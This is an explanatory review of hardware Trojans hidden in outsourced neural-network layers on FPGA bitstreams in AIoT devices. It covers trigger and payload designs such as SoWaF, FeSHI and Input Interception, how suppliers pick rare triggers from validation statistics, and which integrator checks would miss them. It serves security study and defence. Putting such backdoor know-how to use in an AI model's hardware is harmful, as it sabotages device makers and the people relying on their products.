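# Security risks of outsourcing neural network layers to untrusted FPGA bitstreams in AIoT systems

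## Convolutional layers, FPGAs and bitstreams

The Artificial Intelligence of Things (AIoT) consists of connected devices that run AI models themselves, usually with little memory and power, such as a camera that recognises number plates without sending video to a remote server. Some makers run the model on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits are configured by a file called a bitstream. Fitting a neural network onto a small FPGA takes specialist skill, so a maker may build the first and last layers itself and outsource the layers in between to other firms, which can deliver them as finished bitstreams. The system integrator, which combines the layers and is responsible for the finished device, cannot easily read what circuits a bitstream contains, so a supplier could hide malicious logic in a layer that otherwise works.

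### What the layers compute

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes an image or signal through a series of filtering layers. Each layer turns one array of numbers into another, called a feature map, which is the input to the next layer.

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights fixed by training. The layer places a filter over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it, and adds the products to get one output value. For example, if the patch holds 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the filter holds 1, 0, −1 and 2, the output is 1 + 0 − 3 + 8 = 6. The filter then moves over one position and the layer repeats the calculation.

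LeNet, a small CNN that reads handwritten digits, illustrates how much arithmetic a convolutional layer needs. Its input is a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels. Suppose its first layer has six filters of 5 × 5 weights. Each filter fits in 28 − 5 + 1 = 24 positions along each row and column, so it produces a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 values, called a channel. The six filters together produce a feature map of 6 × 24 × 24 = 3,456 values. *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) uses a feature map of this shape in the worked example of its attack on outsourced layers. Each value takes 25 multiplications, so the layer needs 86,400 for one small image.

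When the input has several channels, as it does in every layer after the first, the filter has a slice of weights for each of them. The general formula for the output value in channel c, row y and column x is

F(c, y, x) = b(c) + Σₙ Σⱼ Σₖ W(c, n, j, k) · I(n, y + j, x + k)

where I is the input, W the weights, b a constant that the layer adds to each channel (the bias), n counts the input channels, and j and k run over the rows and columns of the filter. The output has as many channels as the layer has filters.

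Because of the sum over n, the middle layers need a lot of computation. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) lists the layer shapes of a CNN that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). The shapes imply 3 × 3 filters, which means the first layer needs about 1.6 million multiply-and-add steps per image and the second about 29 million. The last layer, which turns 512 values into ten, needs 5,120. An integrator that keeps the first and last layers in-house therefore does little of the computation itself.

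Activation functions and pooling come between the convolutions. An activation function changes each value separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Pooling shrinks the feature map, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so that a 24 × 24 channel becomes 12 × 12. Fully connected layers come near the end, and each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last one outputs the logits, one score per class, and the device reports the class with the highest score.

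Odetola and colleagues point out that convolutional layers need the most computation and fully connected layers the most memory. LeNet's first convolutional layer has 150 filter weights and uses each one 576 times per image. The digit recognition network of Ahmed and colleagues has a fully connected layer that turns 784 pixels into 256 values, which takes 200,704 weights, each used once per image.

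Small chips have limited room for those weights, so designers usually quantise them, which means storing each number in fewer bits. The 200,704 weights take about 800 kilobytes at the 32 bits common in training, 200 kilobytes at 8 bits and 25 at one bit. *2L-3W* (Odetola, Groves and Hasan, 2019) cut LeNet's weights to 8 bits and its feature maps to 24. The chip still classified the test digit correctly as a 4, but its intermediate values differed from the software's. One value in the second convolutional layer was −229.2 in the software and −270.6 on the chip. A buyer who compares a chip with the software therefore has to allow for some difference, even when the chip is correct.

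### What an FPGA contains

A device maker can also do this arithmetic on a cloud server, which reduces privacy and adds delay, or on another kind of chip. *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares the chips. Graphics processors have high throughput and mature software but draw a lot of power. Application-specific chips (ASICs) are the fastest and most efficient, but they are very expensive to develop and cannot be changed after fabrication. FPGAs have lower peak performance than either, but they respond quickly, use little energy in small devices, and can be reconfigured with a new design whenever the model changes. They are probably the better choice for a product that sells in modest numbers and may need a new model next year.

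An FPGA is a large grid of small, general-purpose parts with switchable wiring between them. Most of the logic happens in look-up tables, which are tiny memories that store truth tables (Gerstlauer, 2018, *SoC Design, Lecture 14*). A six-input table holds one output bit for each of the 64 possible inputs, so it can implement any logic function of six bits. Flip-flops each hold one bit from one clock tick to the next. Block memory stores weights and feature maps on the chip, and multiplier blocks, which data sheets call DSP slices, multiply and add directly. Configuring the chip means filling in the truth tables and setting the wiring switches.

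Much of the research on malicious neural network layers uses the Zynq-7020, a modest chip from Xilinx (now part of AMD). The table lists the chip's resources, taken from Xilinx's *Zynq 7000 SoC Overview* (2018), and the share of each that Ahmed and colleagues' photograph classifier uses with every layer quantised to one bit.

| Part | What it does | Number on the Zynq-7020 | Share the CNN fills |
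|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | Logic | 53,200 | 47.87% |
| Flip-flops | Hold single bits between clock ticks | 106,400 | 29.70% |
| Block memory | Stores weights and feature maps | 140 blocks, 4.9 megabits | 71.07% |
| DSP slices | Multiply and add | 220 | 0% |

The classifier needs no multiplier blocks because look-up tables can do its one-bit arithmetic, but it fills most of the block memory even though it is a small network by current standards. With ordinary multi-bit weights, the number of multipliers becomes the limit. If all 220 did one multiplication per clock tick, LeNet's first layer would take at least 393 ticks, or about 4 microseconds at the 100 MHz clock that Ahmed and colleagues use. The 29-million-step layer would take over 130,000 ticks.

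The Zynq-7020 combines FPGA logic with two Arm processor cores on one chip, and the logic and the cores share access to the main memory. Digilent sells it on a low-cost board, the PYNQ-Z1, with 512 megabytes of memory. Programmers can control the logic from Python and load an FPGA design much as they would load a software library. Researchers still use boards of this class for work on small devices. *FPGA-Accelerated RISC-V ISA Extensions for Efficient Neural Network Inference on Edge Devices* (2025), for example, gives measurements from the related PYNQ-Z2.

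According to Digilent's *PYNQ-Z1 Reference Manual*, the processor starts first and runs a boot program that reads the bitstream and configures the logic. Circuits in the logic can then interrupt the processor and can read and write main memory directly, without the processor copying each value. Neural network layers need this access to receive images and return results quickly. A malicious circuit with the same connection could also read or change data in main memory other than feature maps.

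### From trained model to bitstream

A design goes through several forms before it reaches the chip, and each is harder for a person to understand than the one before.

1. Engineers train the network on ordinary computers, usually in a software framework such as PyTorch or Keras. The result is a description of the layers and a file of weights.
2. They express each layer as a C++ function. Odetola, Groves and Hasan did this by hand, with the weights copied into the code. Tools such as FINN and hls4ml now generate the C++ from the trained model.
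3. A high-level synthesis tool translates the C++ into register-transfer code, written in a hardware language such as Verilog or VHDL. This code sets out which registers hold which values at each clock tick and what logic lies between them. AMD's *Building and Running an HLS Component* (2026) has engineers run a test program on the C++ first, and then run the same test on a simulation of the register-transfer code.
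4. Logic synthesis turns the register-transfer code into a netlist, a list of look-up tables, flip-flops and other elements with the connections between them.
5. Placement and routing assign every element of the netlist to a physical site on one particular chip model and choose the wires that join them. The signals must arrive in time for the next clock tick, and getting a crowded design to meet that limit can take many attempts.
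6. The tool writes the resulting settings into the bitstream. Chip vendors have historically kept the format of this file to themselves.

AMD's *Vivado Design Suite User Guide* (2025) describes partial bitstreams, which change one region of a chip while the rest keeps running, if the designers planned the region and its connections in advance. In principle, an integrator could keep its own layers on a chip and load another supplier's layer beside them. Alternatively, it could split the network over several chips, one per supplier.

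### Why makers buy the work in

None of these steps is secret, and AMD supplies the tools, but making a network fit on the chip is difficult and takes a lot of trial and error. An engineer has to choose how many multiplications run in parallel, how many bits each number gets, and which data stay in the limited block memory. A bad choice in one layer can make the whole design too large for the chip, and the engineer often learns this late. High-level synthesis tools estimate how much of the chip a design will use, but *wa-hls4ml* (2025) describes those estimates as typically inaccurate, and a more reliable answer can take hours for each version of the design. The paper proposes a neural network that predicts resource use in seconds.

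*Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) still describes FPGA development as complex and requiring significant expertise. A firm that makes doorbells or pump sensors may not employ anyone with that expertise. Odetola and colleagues say firms outsource to reach the market sooner, make better use of a small chip, and gain access to the latest techniques. In 2021 they described the practice as already frequent and expected it to grow.

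Automatic tools give reason to doubt that expectation. According to *hls4ml* (2025), the tool of that name supports all the major deep learning libraries and FPGAs from a wide range of vendors, and it lets users trade speed against chip area. A competent software team can get a small network running this way without hiring a hardware firm. The team still depends on other people's code, because the tool writes the hardware description and few users will read it. Specialists are likely to keep their advantage longer for larger networks on small chips.

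### What a buyer can still read

Circuit designers use the term third-party IP (intellectual property) for a design that one firm buys from another. The seller can deliver it at almost any stage of the design process, and what the buyer can see of it depends on the stage.

| Form of delivery | What the buyer can read | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| C++ or register-transfer code | The arithmetic, the structure and the designer's names | Simulate it, change it, and run synthesis in-house |
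| Netlist | Individual logic elements and their connections, but no source code | Simulate it, and run placement and routing in-house |
| Encrypted code or netlist | Little: the design tool shows a black box | Simulate it and build it into a larger design |
| Bitstream | A binary file with no names and no module structure | Load it onto the chip and observe what it does |

Hutchings, Taylor and Goeders (2024), in *Toward FPGA Intellectual Property (IP) Encryption from Netlist to Bitstream*, give the fullest account of these differences, though from the viewpoint of a seller concerned about customers copying a design. Tools exist that turn a bitstream back into a netlist, and Hutchings et al. consider them easy to use. The resulting netlist is a flat list of unnamed elements, so a reader has to work out which of thousands of look-up tables belong to a multiplier.

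Encryption does not help the buyer much either. It protects the seller's secrets, and the design tool holds the keys so that it can process the circuit. Hutchings and colleagues cite researchers who extracted such keys from seven vendors' tools and could then decrypt, alter and re-encrypt protected designs. Encryption therefore does not prove that a design is unaltered.

In this literature, "soft IP" consistently means source code, but Hutchings and colleagues use "hard IP" to mean a netlist, while Odetola and colleagues use it to mean a bitstream. The difference matters in a purchase contract because it determines who produces the final bitstream. AMD's tools accept existing IP as register-transfer code or as a netlist, and in both cases the integrator produces the bitstream. A supplier who delivers a bitstream has done every step, and the integrator has no intermediate form to check the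 bitstream against unless it requested one.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is malicious logic hidden in a circuit. It has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. An attacker normally chooses a trigger that rarely or never occurs during testing, so the circuit passes its checks and misbehaves later.

In a simplified version of a Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues built, the layer that produces the ten scores in a digit reader has an added counter, the trigger, that goes up by one with each image. On every fifth image, extra logic swaps the scores for 3 and 7, which is the payload. A handwritten 3 that arrives on the fifth turn is read as a 7, while on the other four turns the layer computes exactly what the trained model would. Two digits in ten are a 3 or a 7, and one image in five sets off the trigger, so in an even mix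 of digits the Trojan causes errors on about 4 images in 100. A tester who restarts the chip before every image would never reach the fifth and would find no errors from the Trojan.

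## How layers are outsourced and what each party sees

The Trojan in the digit reader works because its designer knows which output is the score for 3 and which is for 7. An integrator can withhold that knowledge by building the last layer itself. Two papers from the same group at Tennessee Technological University, one by Odetola and colleagues and the other, *SoWaF*, by Odetola and Hasan (2021), study this arrangement from the attacker's side. They use different Trojans but divide the work between integrator and supplier in nearly the same way.

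### The division of work

1. The integrator trains the network and cuts it into blocks of layers. It keeps the first and last blocks and designs the circuits for them in-house.
2. It sends each middle block to an outside firm, with the block's structure, its trained weights and a specification.
3. It also sends validation feature maps, which are sample inputs for the block with the correct outputs.
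4. The outside firm designs the circuit, runs the sample inputs through it, compares the results with the correct outputs, and returns a bitstream.
5. The integrator loads the in-house and outsourced bitstreams onto one FPGA or several, and connects the blocks.

Suppose the integrator keeps LeNet's first convolution and pooling step and outsources the second convolution and pooling step. The outside firm receives 16 filters, each with six slices of 5 × 5 weights, for a total of 2,400 weights. Each validation sample has an input of 6 × 12 × 12 = 864 values and a correct output of 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 values. A set of 100 samples contains 112,000 numbers and no images or labels.

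A maker with no FPGA engineers could not follow this plan as it stands, because it would still have to build two blocks and connect them to the rest. It could instead run the first and last layers in software on the processor cores of a chip like the Zynq-7020. LeNet's first layer is little work for such a processor. The original plan probably suits a firm with some hardware skill that wants help with the hardest part.

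Neither paper tests the whole arrangement, and joining bitstreams from several firms remains untested. Odetola and colleagues built all of LeNet as one design for a single PYNQ board and put the Trojan into one layer at a time. Both papers also report attacks on the first convolutional layer, which their threat models place out of the attacker's reach, so the relevant results are those for the middle layers.

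### Horizontal collaboration

Odetola and colleagues expect future AIoT systems to spread one network over several small devices, each computing some of the layers and passing its feature map to the next. They call this horizontal collaboration. In vertical collaboration, a small device shares the work with a more powerful machine. In *LEP-CNN* (2019), for example, a connected device runs the layers that need little computation and sends the convolutional and fully connected layers, with encrypted inputs, to a stronger machine nearby.

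*How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?* (Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan, 2020) describes a horizontal system built from Raspberry Pi 3 boards, small general-purpose computers, connected over Ethernet. Each board ran part of LeNet or of AlexNet, a larger CNN that classifies photographs. The researchers chose where to cut the network based on computation, memory and the amount of data each layer passes on. In LeNet, cutting after the first pooling step instead of just before it reduces the data sent to the next device from 3,456 values per image to 864.

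The devices in such a network may come from different vendors. Mohammed and colleagues trust the first and last devices and treat any device in between as a possible attacker. A vendor that supplies a whole device controls its processor, network connection and FPGA logic, so it would be a more powerful attacker than one that supplies only a bitstream. *A Survey on Collaborative DNN Inference for Edge Intelligence* (2022) lists the mix of trusted and untrusted devices as a subject for further research and calls for secure routing between them.

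Researchers had reason to think that splitting a network made it safer, because earlier Trojans depended on information that a supplier of middle layers lacks. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that looked for an exact bit pattern in a small patch of the input image. Other designs required the weights of the whole network. Odetola and Hasan add that a supplier without the last layers cannot tell whether its attack would change the final answer, or how often the integrator would see an error.

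Mohammed and colleagues found that an attacker can do a lot of damage without this information. When one board replaced its layer's weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, LeNet's accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 12.6%, depending on the layer. Guessing randomly among ten digits would give 10%. AlexNet's accuracy fell to between 9% and 16%. These figures must be relative to the undamaged network's accuracy, since the highest values are 100% and AlexNet makes many mistakes even when undamaged. Milder changes did much less damage. Shrinking every weight in a layer by 20% left LeNet at 99.4% or more and AlexNet at 92.5% or more.

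A supplier can therefore ruin the result from any position in the network. But if it did so on every image, the integrator would notice in the first test. To hide the damage, the supplier needs to know what its layer's values normally look like.

### What the outside firm knows

Odetola and colleagues call their attack "gray-box", meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge of the network. Amgain and colleagues assume a simpler arrangement, in which the customer gives a hardware firm the whole model and a few ordinary inputs for checking performance. The table compares the two.

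| Information | Firm that builds middle layers only | Firm that builds the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and weights of its own layers | Yes | Yes, for every layer |
| Sample inputs | Feature maps | A few ordinary inputs, such as images |
| Correct outputs for the samples | Feature maps | Final scores, by running the model |
| Values passed between its own layers | Yes, by running the samples | Yes |
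| Images and labels used in training and testing | No | Not necessarily |
| First and last layers | No | Yes |
| Position of its layers in the network | Not told | Yes |
| Effect of a change on the final answer | Cannot measure it | Can measure it |

The middle-layer firm can infer some of the information withheld from it. Anyone who has worked with LeNet would recognise a layer with six input channels of 12 × 12 values and 16 filters of 5 × 5 weights. If a maker adapts a well-known published network, the shapes of the layers it sends out reveal much of the missing structure. The supplier also knows its customer, and can guess that a firm selling number-plate cameras is using the network to read number plates. Two suppliers could pool what they know, or the integrator could hire two firms that use the same subcontractor.

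The supplier sees only the validation samples, which it sees before delivering the layer. Once the integrator installs the layer, the circuit receives a feature map for every image that the device processes, so a trigger in the circuit can respond to live data that the supplier never saw.

The integrator, by contrast, has the trained model, the images, the labels and the reference model, which is its own software version of the layers. It can calculate the correct output for any input, but it can see little of the circuits that produce the output on the chip.

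### What the validation feature maps reveal

An honest supplier needs validation feature maps to check that its circuit gives the right results and to find out how large the values can get, which it must know to store them in few bits. Odetola and Hasan call handing over such data "a normal industrial practice", but their only citation is *2L-3W*, an earlier paper from their own group, which is weak evidence of what companies do. The practice is still plausible, since a supplier without images has few other ways to test its work.

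The same samples reveal the normal range of values inside the network. The supplier runs them through its layers, records every value, and works out the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. It can then calculate the limits

μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ

If the values follow a Gaussian distribution, about 99.7% of them fall between these limits. For LeNet's first convolutional layer and 100 images, Odetola and colleagues give limits of about −441 and 450, which imply a mean near 5 and a standard deviation near 149. In a feature map of 3,456 values, about nine would fall outside the limits if the distribution were exactly Gaussian.

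They tested how many samples a supplier needs. They collected the values from a fully connected layer of LeNet for 100 digit images and again for 50, and the range of values differed by only 2.73%. In a larger test, they randomly divided 1,000 images into smaller sets and compared each set's three-sigma limits with those of the full 1,000. The table gives the largest differences they report.

| Images in each set | Digits (MNIST) | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
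|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.50% | 0.14% |
| 200 | 1.40% | 2.36% |
| 100 | 2.50% | 3.59% |

A larger sample should give a closer estimate, so the 4.50% for sets of 500 digits is odd, and Odetola and colleagues do not explain it. The comparison also slightly understates the differences, because each small set is part of the thousand images it is measured against. Odetola and colleagues measured at the first convolutional layer, which a real supplier of middle layers would not have. Still, the differences are small at every size, and there is no obvious reason for a middle layer to behave very differently. A hundred samples are probably enough to learn the usual range.

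The paper's theoretical explanation is weaker than its measurements. Odetola and colleagues argue that weights and inputs are both normally distributed, and that by Cramér's theorem the feature maps must be too. That theorem concerns sums of independent variables, whereas a convolution sums products of weights and inputs. Training also shifts the weights away from their initial distribution. These flaws matter little to an attacker, who can count how often each value occurs in the samples without assuming a particular distribution.

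A Trojan designer can use the limits to choose a trigger value that the layer rarely produces. Odetola and colleagues suggest using unrelated validation data as a countermeasure, so that the supplier learns the wrong ranges.

The samples may also reveal something about the images. *LEP-CNN* mentions research on inferring a layer's inputs from its outputs. This would be harder for a supplier that lacks the first layer's weights, but feature maps from an early layer often look roughly like the original picture. Sending feature maps may therefore not keep an integrator's test images private, which matters if they show real people or their homes.

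### Who the attacker could be

A Trojan could enter a delivered layer in several ways, and the integrator's position differs in each. Odetola and Hasan, like Odetola and colleagues, however, treat the supplier as a single untrustworthy party.

A dishonest vendor inserts the Trojan as company policy, or because a government or criminal group pays it to. It controls the design, tests and documentation. It can also supply a clean layer for evaluation and put the Trojan in a later update. A digital signature does not prevent this, because it proves only that the file came from the vendor. However, a vendor that is caught could lose its reputation, its contract and other customers, so a buyer that insists on source code makes the fraud riskier.

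A rogue employee has the same weights and validation samples but has to hide the change from colleagues. Colleagues are more likely to review the C++ code than the netlist, so a change made at a late step in the design is easier to hide. If the tools produce the same file each time, the vendor could catch the change by having a second engineer rebuild the bitstream from the reviewed source and compare the two files.

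An honest vendor can also unknowingly deliver a Trojan. Amgain and colleagues describe a malicious toolchain (the software that turns a design into a bitstream) that corrupts the assignment of weights to the chip's memory blocks. The vendor's source code would be clean, so reviewing it would not reveal the Trojan. The integrator's own layers may be at risk too, since the integrator probably builds them with the same chip maker's tools.

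An attacker could also alter the finished file on its way to the integrator or on the device itself. In this case a signature helps, if the integrator checks it and the attacker does not have the vendor's signing key.

### How realistic the threat is

Public evidence that firms buy single CNN layers as bitstreams is hard to find, and neither Odetola and colleagues nor Odetola and Hasan name a firm that has done so. Contracts of this kind are usually private, so firms may still be doing this, but the threat model depends on the assumption that they are.

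The nearest thing on the open market is the marketplace run by AWS (2026), where outside firms sell ready-made FPGA designs that run on its cloud servers. Sellers can now create these listings themselves, with up to 15 FPGA images in each. AWS requires them to bundle the images with a server package that contains the drivers and libraries. According to an answer on Amazon's support forum, *AWS AFI generated by F1 instance*, Amazon produces the bitstream from an encrypted design that the user uploads, and gives nobody, including that user, access to the bitstream.

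This shows that customers will run FPGA designs they cannot read. The products differ from the AIoT case, however, because they are accelerators for rented servers in data centres, and a large company between seller and buyer generates the bitstream itself. A maker of small devices that receives a bitstream directly from a supplier has no such intermediary.

Two well-known security cases involve FPGAs, and both are disputed. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold for uses including military equipment. They said the backdoor was in the silicon, not in any file a customer loads. They extracted a secret key by measuring the chip's electrical emissions, and said the key would let an attacker switch off the security features, read the unencrypted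 bitstream or destroy the chip.

An early draft became public in May 2012, and blogs reported that China had put backdoors in American chips. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever saying this. But Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes wording that invited the misunderstanding. It described an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer".

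Microsemi rejected the finding. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it said there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". It also said that the researchers had to connect the chip physically to custom equipment, and that it could not verify their claims without the technical details. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had confirmed that the backdoor was the factory's test interface, and that only a new chip design could remove it completely. The most reasonable reading is that the manufacturer left a powerful access route in the chip for its own use and outsiders found a way in. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone planted it to attack customers.

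The other case involves Cisco, many of whose routers, switches and firewalls use an FPGA in secure boot, a process meant to ensure that the device starts only genuine software. Cisco (2019) disclosed that the code managing updates to this FPGA made an improper check. An attacker with administrator access to the device's operating system could write a modified image to the chip, and then either disable the device or interfere with secure boot. Red Balloon Security found the flaw, and its *Thrangrycat* (2019) attributes it to a series of hardware design mistakes.

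In *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, Kataria, Housley and colleagues (2019) describe editing the bitstream directly, exploiting the fairly simple way it stores the settings for the chip's input and output pins. They say the technique works reliably on every Cisco Trust Anchor module that uses a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA, and that an attacker could do it remotely and leave hidden code in the chip.

Cisco classed the flaw as requiring local access and high privileges. But according to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, an attacker could reportedly exploit it remotely by combining it with a separate flaw in Cisco's web interface. Tenable also notes that Cisco disputed Red Balloon's claim that the flaw affects its Trust Anchor module, which secure boot relies on. Cisco said it knew of no malicious use. Fixing most devices required reprogramming them on site, and a failed attempt could leave the hardware unusable.

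The Cisco case is the more useful precedent for an AIoT integrator because it shows that skilled people can change what an FPGA does by editing its bitstream, without the source code. An attacker could therefore tamper with a delivery or attack a device after installation. The case is not evidence about dishonest vendors, because Cisco's mistake was a faulty check, not a planted circuit.

Amgain and colleagues overstate both cases by citing them as documented silicon backdoors. They do acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed on deep-learning accelerators. This is only mildly reassuring, because few buyers would recognise an attack. As they point out, a Trojan that waits for months and then acts occasionally would look like a random hardware fault.

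The attacker's motive is a useful guide to the risk. A vendor that sabotages its customers' products risks its whole business, and it would gain very little from making a doorbell misread a few faces. For most small makers, an ordinary design error in an outsourced layer is a much more likely cause of wrong answers than sabotage. Integrators of number-plate cameras, industrial controls or military equipment have more reason to worry, because someone could profit from a mistake at the right moment.

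## Trojans designed with knowledge of only the outsourced layers

A supplier that has learned the usual range of its layer's values can use values outside that range to trigger a Trojan. Researchers at Tennessee Technological University have published three Trojans that work this way. The first, from 2019, assumes the supplier builds the whole network. The other two, SoWaF and FeSHI, both from 2021, need only the middle layers.

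### The Input Interception Attack

In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) wanted to fix a weakness in earlier Trojans. Many of those activated only on a special image, which the device might never receive. Values inside the network are a more dependable trigger, because every image produces thousands of them and a few are always extreme.

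The researchers ran 100 validation images through LeNet and recorded the outputs of the first fully connected layer. They then picked ranges between three and four standard deviations from the mean, such as 1,833 to 1,943. When an output falls in a chosen range during operation, the Trojan replaces the next image with a stored one and then resets. The layers still compute correctly, so checking the weights would reveal nothing. Replaying the misread image on its own would also probably give the right answer, because the previous image triggered the Trojan.

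The Trojan fired on 20 of 1,000 images. It needed about 0.9% more look-up tables in LeNet and 2.1% more in a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, with no extra block memory. Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan did not measure the loss of accuracy. With an even mix of digits, 20 substitutions would cause about 18 errors, because a stored 3 does no harm when the real digit is also a 3.

A supplier of middle layers never handles the input image, so it cannot use this payload. The three researchers proposed splitting the network among unrelated hardware firms as a defence, arguing that this would make inserting a Trojan "ineffective". Two years later they devised an attack on this arrangement.

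### SoWaF: filters in the wrong order

The SoWaF trigger checks one position in one channel of a feature map. The attacker uses the validation samples to choose a range of values that this position rarely takes. When the value falls in that range during inference, the payload changes the order in which the layer uses its weight channels.

Odetola and Hasan do not make fully clear what gets shuffled, but it must be the filters. They count six channels to shuffle in LeNet's first layer, which has six filters and only one input channel. Each filter still computes correct values, but these end up in another filter's channel, so the next layer multiplies them by weights meant for that filter's output. Suppose two channels hold 10 and 1 at some position, and the next layer's weights for them are 2 and −3. The correct sum is 20 − 3 = 17, but swapping the channels gives 2 − 30 = −28.

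If each bias moves with its filter, the feature map contains the same numbers in a different order, so its mean, standard deviation and histogram do not change. An integrator who monitored only such statistics at the layer boundary would miss SoWaF, but comparing each value with the reference model's would reveal the attack on the first image that triggered it.

Odetola and Hasan first tried the idea on a small example, where shuffling three filters changed 72% of the output values by more than 95%. They then built the Trojan into LeNet and LeNet-3D, a version with colour input for CIFAR-10, and ran five sets of 200 images through each. In the first convolutional layer, the Trojan fired on 5 to 9 images per set (2.5% to 4.5%), and they report similar behaviour in other layers.

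The paper gives no accuracy figures. Its small example makes it likely that a shuffled layer ruins the network's answer, but the paper does not show how often this happens.

### FeSHI: zeroing the feature map

Odetola and colleagues start from the three-sigma limits of a layer's values and choose a trigger range beyond them. They accept a range if it occurs at most 25 times in the validation samples, a limit they equate with a 10% chance of the Trojan firing. That would imply 250 samples, but they use 100 elsewhere in the paper.

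FeSHI's trigger has three versions. The layer-wise version checks every value in the feature map, the channel-wise version checks one channel, and the index-wise version checks a single value. In LeNet's first convolutional layer, they check 3,456, 576 and 1 values respectively. Checking more values makes the Trojan activate more often and slows the layer down.

Each version can also be static or dynamic. A static trigger uses the same range for every image. A tester who suspected this could feed the layer extreme values, so Odetola and colleagues added a dynamic trigger that stores five ranges and uses one of them for each image. A small pseudo-random circuit picks the range, using a value in the incoming data as its seed.

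They describe the result as random, but it is random only to an observer who does not know the circuit. In their description, the choice depends only on the input, so the same feature map should produce the same behaviour every time. An integrator who has saved the input that led to a suspicious result can replay it and expect to see the error again. This does not hold for the Input Interception Attack or for the counter that Ahmed and colleagues put in their digit reader.

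Once triggered, the payload sets a chosen share of the feature map to zero. Odetola and colleagues tested several settings in two layers of LeNet to find out how large that share must be.

| Loss of accuracy | Values set to zero, first convolutional layer | Values set to zero, second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 38% |
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |

Erasing 90% of a layer leaves the network no better than guessing. LeNet tolerates smaller losses fairly well, and a supplier has to erase well over half of a layer to make it give wrong answers half the time.

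The payload is conspicuous to anyone who looks at the layer's values. If the values are centred near zero, erasing a random half of them halves the variance and lowers the standard deviation by about 29%, although Odetola and colleagues say that zeroing half of the second convolutional layer leaves the range, mean and standard deviation similar. Erasing 90% lowers the standard deviation by about two thirds.

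### How often the triggers fire

Odetola and colleagues ran FeSHI on five sets of 200 images for each network. The next table gives their trigger counts for LeNet's first convolutional layer. The last column is a calculation for comparison, which assumes that the trigger responds to any value beyond the three-sigma limits and that the values are independent and Gaussian. Each value then has a 0.27% chance of setting off the Trojan, and the chance that at least one of n values does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)ⁿ.

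| Version | Values watched | Times fired per 200 images | Share of images | Share expected for the whole three-sigma tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | 3,456 | 10 to 20 | 5% to 10% | 99.99% |
| Channel-wise | 576 | 4 to 15 | 2% to 7.5% | 79% |
| Index-wise | 1 | 0 to 5 | 0% to 2.5% | 0.27% |

A layer-wise trigger on the whole tail would therefore fire on practically every image, and the first test would expose it. The attacker must choose a much narrower interval inside the tail. For the trigger to fire on 7.5% of images, the middle of the reported range, each value could have only about a 1 in 44,000 chance of falling in that interval.

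The reported counts do not fit the assumption that values are independent, though. Under that assumption, narrowing the trigger from the whole layer to one of six channels should cut the firings to roughly a sixth, from about 15 per 200 images to between two and three, but Odetola and colleagues counted 4 to 15. The index-wise trigger fired up to 5 times, when independent values and the same range would give almost none. They may have chosen a different range for each version. More likely, extreme values cluster, so that a few images, such as digits in very thick strokes, produce many of them at once. A Trojan of this kind could then fire mostly on certain kinds of input, and an integrator whose test images contain few of them could miss it.

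These rates also suggest that the index-wise version would be harder to notice. A clean LeNet misreads about 1% of digits. If the payload erased enough to cause a 90% loss of accuracy, layer-wise firing on 5% to 10% of images would raise the error rate to between 5% and 10%, and customers would complain. The index-wise version would raise it to about 3% at worst, and would have no effect on some sets of 200 images. It would be even harder to notice in a network that already makes many mistakes, such as the CIFAR-10 classifier of Ahmed and colleagues, which is wrong on about 16% of photographs without any Trojan.

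All these counts come from the first convolutional layer. The second, which a supplier might actually receive, has only 1,024 output values in LeNet. By the same calculation, values anywhere in the three-sigma tail would still set off a layer-wise trigger on 94% of images and a channel-wise trigger on 16%. Odetola and colleagues say the other layers behave like the first, so the conclusion probably holds for them too, though the exact rates may differ.

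### Whether feature maps are Gaussian

Odetola and colleagues misapply Cramér's theorem when they argue that feature maps are Gaussian. Cramér proved that if the sum of two independent variables is Gaussian, each variable must be Gaussian. They apply the theorem to products instead of sums, and they also reverse it by inferring the distribution of the result from those of the variables.

The central limit theorem would have been a better starting point, but it gives little assurance that the outputs of LeNet's first layer are close to Gaussian. The theorem implies that a sum of many weakly related terms of similar size is approximately Gaussian. After training, the weights are fixed, so each output is a weighted sum of 25 pixels. In a picture of a digit, most pixels are black and neighbouring pixels usually match, so the terms are strongly related.

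Measurements on other networks mostly go against the claim. In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) examined several architectures and datasets and found that long-tailed distributions, such as the Weibull, described the features much better than Gaussian ones. The tails grew longer in deeper layers. Pairs of features also tended to take extreme values together, which fits the clustering in FeSHI's trigger counts.

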